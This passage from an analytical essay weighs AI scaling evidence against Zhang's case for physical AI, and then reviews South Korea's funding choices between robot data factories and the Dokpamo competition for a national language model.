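Honglak Lee, chief AI scientist at LG AI Research, takes the opposing view in the lab's *AI Scientist & AI Victor*, speaking to the go champion Lee Sedol. Honglak Lee says new algorithms used to raise great hopes and then stop improving, but the transformer keeps improving as developers feed it more data. Virtually all data can become tokens, so developers always have more to feed it. Honglak Lee sees no limit yet and hopes this could lead to AGI and even superintelligence.

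The point about tokens matters most for Zhang. If camera images, fingertip readings and joint angles are just more tokens, then the missing senses are missing training data, which scaling can supply. Honglak Lee also calls physical AI a crucial long-term direction for Korea, so he and Zhang are closer than their slogans suggest. Park Jongwoo, a roboticist at SNU, is more sceptical. Asia Economy's *It Is Too Early for AI Omnipotence* (2026) quotes him as saying that vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements, cannot close the gap in handling objects with data alone. If Park is right, a physical GPT would disappoint even with the data Zhang asks for. The robots that learned to spread peanut butter once they had more demonstrations are some evidence against Park's view.

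Scaling has worked well for language so far, but progress from size alone should slow down. In past models, the part of the error that training can remove shrank roughly as C^(−α), where C is the computing used. With α at 0.05, halving that part takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing.

OpenAI's progress in pretraining has sped up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company published its record of how well its base models predict text they have not seen, using its own code as the test. Perplexity is e raised to the average error, so an average error of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens. From these data, the evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through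 2025. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, as it had in mathematics.

This is strong evidence that progress in language modelling has not stalled. It is weaker evidence for scaling in the strict sense, because the fall was faster than the scaling law predicts, which suggests that better methods caused much of it. It bears only indirectly on Zhang's claim, since a model can become very good at predicting code without becoming any better at predicting what a full cup will do when a robot tilts it.

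In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks whose results can be verified and on open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof, so developers can let a model try millions of times and reinforce whatever works. Much physical work is also verifiable in principle, since anyone can see whether a cup is on the table. But each real attempt takes time and may break the cup, and "clean the room" has no agreed finishing point. The lag in robotics may therefore owe less to the lack of a body than to the time and damage involved in real trials. If so, fast and accurate simulation would provide much of what Zhang expects from real-world experience.

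### A test that could decide

Suppose a robot's failure rate at household work follows E = E∞ + kN^(−α), where N is the amount of training, k and α are constants, and E∞ is the failure rate that would remain however much the robot trained. Honglak Lee's hope, extended to robots, is that E∞ is no higher than a person's failure rate for a model trained on enough recorded data. Zhang's research programme implies that E∞ is higher than a person's failure rate until the robot learns from its own actions.

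One could test Zhang's claim that human-level AI has to keep learning through its own sensors by putting two copies of the same model into robots in unfamiliar homes for some months. One copy would keep its parameters fixed, though it could write notes, and the other would go on learning from its sensors. Both would make coffee, clean and fetch fruit, and the experimenters would repeat the trial with larger and larger models. If the fixed copy came to match a person's reliability, Zhang would be wrong. If it levelled off short of that while the other kept improving and forgot nothing important, a larger model would not be enough. The robot contests of 2026 could not show this, because they compared different models over short trials.

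## What Korea should build: language models or physical AI

South Korea cannot wait for a trial like that before deciding what to fund. In 2026 its government was paying for both language models and robots. Zhang clearly wanted more money for robots, but his view of the country's own language models is much less clear.

### Zhang on Korean language models

He was most direct at the September 2026 forum, where he said Korea was 30 years behind in large language models and in accumulating text and image data, whereas physical AI was only beginning. He said the country should invest more in "data factories" because it was strong in manufacturing data. According to 박, he ended by saying that Korea had missed its opportunity in language models and had to seize the one in physical AI.

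Thirty years cannot literally describe the models, because LG released the first version of its language model, Exaone, in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Zhang may have meant the data, since people have been posting text and pictures on the public web for about that long. 박 does not report Zhang saying that Korea should stop funding language models.

Zhang does not seem to have commented publicly on Exaone, Naver's model HyperCLOVA X, SNU's joint AI centre with Naver, or the government's competition to develop a Korean model, though he may have done so in the Korean press in the past few years. His remark about a missed opportunity is too general to count as a verdict on any of them.

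### Humanoids for factories

In the June 2026 interview, Zhang explained his strategy by comparing Korea with its two larger rivals. The United States is using its capital to seek a monopoly on the platform, a physical GPT. China is using cheap mass production to take over the supply chain. He told 진 that Korea's answer is to use its manufacturing base to develop humanoids specialised for factories and other industrial sites.

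There is a good case for starting in factories. A factory repeats the same jobs thousands of times, in a place its owner can rearrange to suit a robot, and many of the likely customers are Korean. But Zhang also said that Korea should lead in intelligence platforms, as he says the Americans are trying to do, and not just produce robots. The two aims are compatible if a model trained in factories can later be extended to other work. However, Google's trial on the Mercedes-Benz production lines suggests that specialising may not protect Korea from American competition.

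The data factory is meant to produce training data from the manufacturing base. 진 describes it as infrastructure for collecting, processing and training on large amounts of data about movement, sight and touch. On 29 July 2026 the government announced that it would build such facilities and develop a Korean robot foundation model. It also planned humanoids for ten industries, with commercial use by 2028, and aimed to make Korea the world leader in physical AI by 2030. The plan depends on manufacturers letting others record processes they may regard as trade secrets.

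Zhang also wants large companies such as Samsung Electronics and Hyundai Motor to act as "robot foundries", because start-ups may struggle to manufacture robots alone. A chip foundry makes chips that other companies design. A foundry works best when it does not compete with its customers. Hyundai owns the humanoid maker Boston Dynamics, so a start-up might hesitate to give Hyundai a design.

Zhang named two weaknesses, a cautious investment culture and a shortage of specialists. He recommended bold, Silicon Valley-style investment to secure the key people, and closer links between Korea's chip, battery and display industries. He gave government policy an A minus. He approved of how quickly the government had started and how it had brought together robot buyers, hardware makers and AI companies, but he wanted more money and more drive.

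### The six experts' scorecard

Zhang was one of six experts whose views 진 collected in August. Choi Hong-seop of Maum AI and Hwang Geon-pil of the cooking-robot maker Aniai each gave the policy an A, and Cho Nam-min of Angel Robotics gave it a B. Kim Yong-seok of Gachon University and Eom Yun-seol of the robot maker AeiRobot approved of its direction without giving a grade. Choi said his A was for direction and determination more than for results.

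Eom made the most specific case for Korea. She said a country will want humanoids if it has a shrinking workforce, high wages and strong manufacturing, and that only Korea has all three. In her view, the United States lacks factories and its workforce is not shrinking, while China still has plenty of affordable workers. She exaggerates the lack of American factories, since the United States remains one of the world's largest manufacturers. Strong demand in Korea also does not guarantee sales for Korean companies, since Korean factories could buy Chinese robots.

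Choi wanted the government to be the first customer for Korean robots. He argued that research grants produce papers and prototypes, but not production lines or maintenance teams. Without sales, output stays low, prices stay high and robots collect little data. He proposed that public bodies such as hospitals, railways and power stations give priority to Korean robots that meet set standards, and tolerate some early failures. This would do more for Zhang's "data flywheel" than a data factory alone, because robots at work would encounter problems that nobody had thought to stage.

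Others objected to the focus on humanoids. Hwang said the goal was to solve problems at work with whatever shape of machine that took, and Cho wanted more attention to wearable robots that assist people. Eom warned against spending only on AI and neglecting hardware. In a separate interview with 진, Choi said that the same AI model moves different robots differently, and that Chinese companies develop the body, the model and the data together. If he is right, data collected on one Korean robot will be less useful for another, and a foundry that builds many different bodies could worsen the problem.

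Five of the six experts run AI or robotics companies, and Kim chairs an alliance for AI chips. Their approval of a policy that supports their industry is therefore weak evidence that the policy is good. Several of their criticisms also match their business interests.

### Zhang's commercial interest

Zhang's company, Tommoro Robotics, would benefit from much of what he recommends. Data factories could supply training data for its models, and foundries could build its robots' bodies. It already receives public support. In September 2026 the ministry for small businesses selected it for a programme that gives research money to companies with private investors. It will use the grant to develop a foundation model for humanoids of different designs, along with software that lets factory workers give robots instructions, 진 reports.

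이데일리's *피지컬AI, 10시간 이상 버텨야 산업용"…투모로로보틱스 상용화 시동* (2026) also describes the company's push into the market, and puts the standard for an industrial robot at ten hours or more of steady work. A robot that does one job a minute makes 600 attempts in ten hours. At the 96% success rate of Google's factory trial, it would fail about 24 times. To have a 50% chance of finishing without a failure, it would need to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

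For robot bodies, Tommoro Robotics has a July agreement with Rainbow Robotics. It covers humanoids that make their own decisions at industrial sites, according to 이데일리.

This is a reason to look for independent support when Zhang asks for more public money for data factories, though it doesn't make his argument wrong. The June interview mentions his company prominently. Zhang made the request in the September talk, but 박's report of that talk identifies him only as a professor and the chair of the K-Humanoid Alliance.

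### The competition for a Korean language model

The government's main language-model programme is the Independent AI Foundation Model Project, which Koreans call *Dokpamo* for short. In *AI들의 풍경* (2025), Lee Hong-joo, a management professor at the Catholic University of Korea, describes its origins. By late 2024 many people in Korean companies had concluded that they could not afford to develop a competitive model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which suggested that a good model might need far fewer graphics processors than those people had assumed. In August 2025 the government chose five consortia. It planned to evaluate them every six months and to have two left in 2027. Their models were to reach about 95% of the performance of the world's best.

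Naver Cloud and NC AI went out in the first round. Motif Technologies, a small company, joined late and competed with LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage in the second. 안 (2026), in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*, gives the scores that the science ministry announced on 18 August:

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum points | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and fourth |
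|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

Motif was eliminated, although its model had scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' general index of AI performance, the best result for any Korean model. The figure comes from 이 (2026), in *[시론] 독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는*, a column by Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University. Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung said Motif had done worse on usability, as 정 (2026) reported in *[뉴스줌인] 독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*. The user scores in the table carried the least weight but varied the most, so they could outweigh a lead on the benchmarks.

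Whether this was fair depends on what the competition is for. Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University accepts that a good exam score does not guarantee a good service, but warns against penalising innovative latecomers in 김 (2026), *[김장현의 테크와 사람] 〈107〉우리만의 '독파모'를 찾아서*. Lee Seung-hyun wanted the third round to measure usability with figures such as response time and running cost. He also wanted foreign indexes to count for no more than 20 to 30% of the result, so that public money would not be spent on climbing a foreign leaderboard, according to 서 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*.

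In late September there were reports that the government might abandon the project for something larger. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon, a former head of LG AI Research, wrote on Facebook on 30 September that the project would continue and that Korea should also attempt frontier AI, 정 reported. Ryu gave details two days later in an interview published as 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. The third evaluation would cut the three teams to two. A separate programme would invest about 4.7 trillion won, roughly $3.2 billion, and seek a similar amount from private investors. Ryu said Korea could not catch up by giving each company another thousand graphics processors.

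*정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026, ZDNet Korea) reports that the government planned to invite applications in December 2026, once parliament had passed the budget, and to choose the recipients around February 2027, when the third evaluation ends. The planned state investment is almost five times the 1 trillion won that the K-Humanoid Alliance was expected to attract by 2030. The two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the government has not accepted the idea that Korea's chance in language models is gone.

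### The case for and against domestic models

LG's researchers made the case for domestic models in a September 2025 interview with Asia Economy. Lim Woohyung said that Korea could use foreign systems if AI had only a minor influence, but that AI may affect all of daily work, shared norms and national culture, so Korea should not become technologically dependent. Honglak Lee added that companies that start late get less for their money. Both had an interest in making this case because LG was competing for government support. They also conceded that Korean computing resources were far behind those of Chinese companies with state support, and said LG would compensate with specialised models and high-quality data from industry, which is close to Zhang's strategy for robots.

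In *독파모와 프런티어 AI를 계속 가져가야 하는 다섯 가지 이유* (2026), Lee Seung-hyun, who supports the project, says its critics ask why Korea doesn't just use American or Chinese models. ChatGPT had 23.45 million monthly users in Korea in April 2026. American models perform better, and Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are cheap. 헤럴드경제 미주판's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026) reports criticism of the government for reconsidering the project after putting 200 billion won (about $140 million) into it.

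Lee Hong-joo writes that before the competition began, some Korean researchers questioned whether Korea could keep improving a model against companies with far more processors. Some wanted to spend the limited money on physical AI or on small models that run on a user's own device. Their views independently support Zhang's priorities, though Lee Hong-joo does not name the researchers or say how many there were.

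The American policy expert Merve Hickok made a similar argument in 헤럴드경제 in early 2026. A Korean model would need continuing investment to stay among the best, while companies can already run open models on their own machines without sending data abroad. Hickok proposed small models trained on Korean language, culture and law, along with work on efficiency and safety testing. But the article converts 200 billion won to $73.5 billion, more than 500 times the correct amount. The actual sum was modest by the standards of AI development, so the objection to its size is much weaker, though it applies better to the new programme.

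Ryu's target makes that programme harder to justify on performance alone. He called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and hoped to come close to China's best open models. If Korea succeeds, it will have spent billions on a model about as good as ones it could download. It would gain control, which would matter if foreign developers stopped releasing their models or changed the terms of use. The spending is best understood as insurance against those changes, and its value depends on how likely they are.

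### Whether robots need a Korean language model

Zhang's advice would be hard to follow if leadership in physical AI required a domestic language model. Developers commonly build robot foundation models by taking a model already trained on text and images and training it further on recordings of movement. The first stage supplies general knowledge, such as what a bracket is, and the second teaches the robot to pick one up. Tommoro Robotics itself plans to connect video, language and sensor data to action. General language models succeeded in the 2026 robot tests, which also counts against the view of Doosan Robotics' chief executive that physical AI is a separate problem.

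So Korean robot makers need a good language model, but not necessarily a Korean one. They could train an open Chinese model on Korean factory data. They would not need the largest model either, since a robot on a production line often has to react without waiting for a distant data centre. 진 reported in August that Tommoro Robotics is working with Intel to test physical AI that runs locally. A small model of the kind Hickok recommends might suit such a robot better than a frontier model, although developers can use a large model to train a small one.

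진's scorecard lists Korea's own AI models and its manufacturing as national strengths. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University told 서 that a sovereign model has to suit the country's manufacturing as well as its language and security needs. Both points suggest that a domestic model would help, but they don't show that robots built on a foreign model would work less well. Developers could check this by training a Korean and a Chinese model on the same factory recordings and comparing how well the robots work.

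For now, Korea could probably lead in factory robots without leading in language models, as long as good open models remain available. That would become harder if the best closed models kept widening their lead over open ones in controlling robots. Their owners could then combine them with factory data from anywhere, and Korean manufacturers might end up supplying data and robot bodies for someone else's platform. Zhang's plan for physical AI would then depend on the outcome of the language-model race, which he says Korea has already missed.
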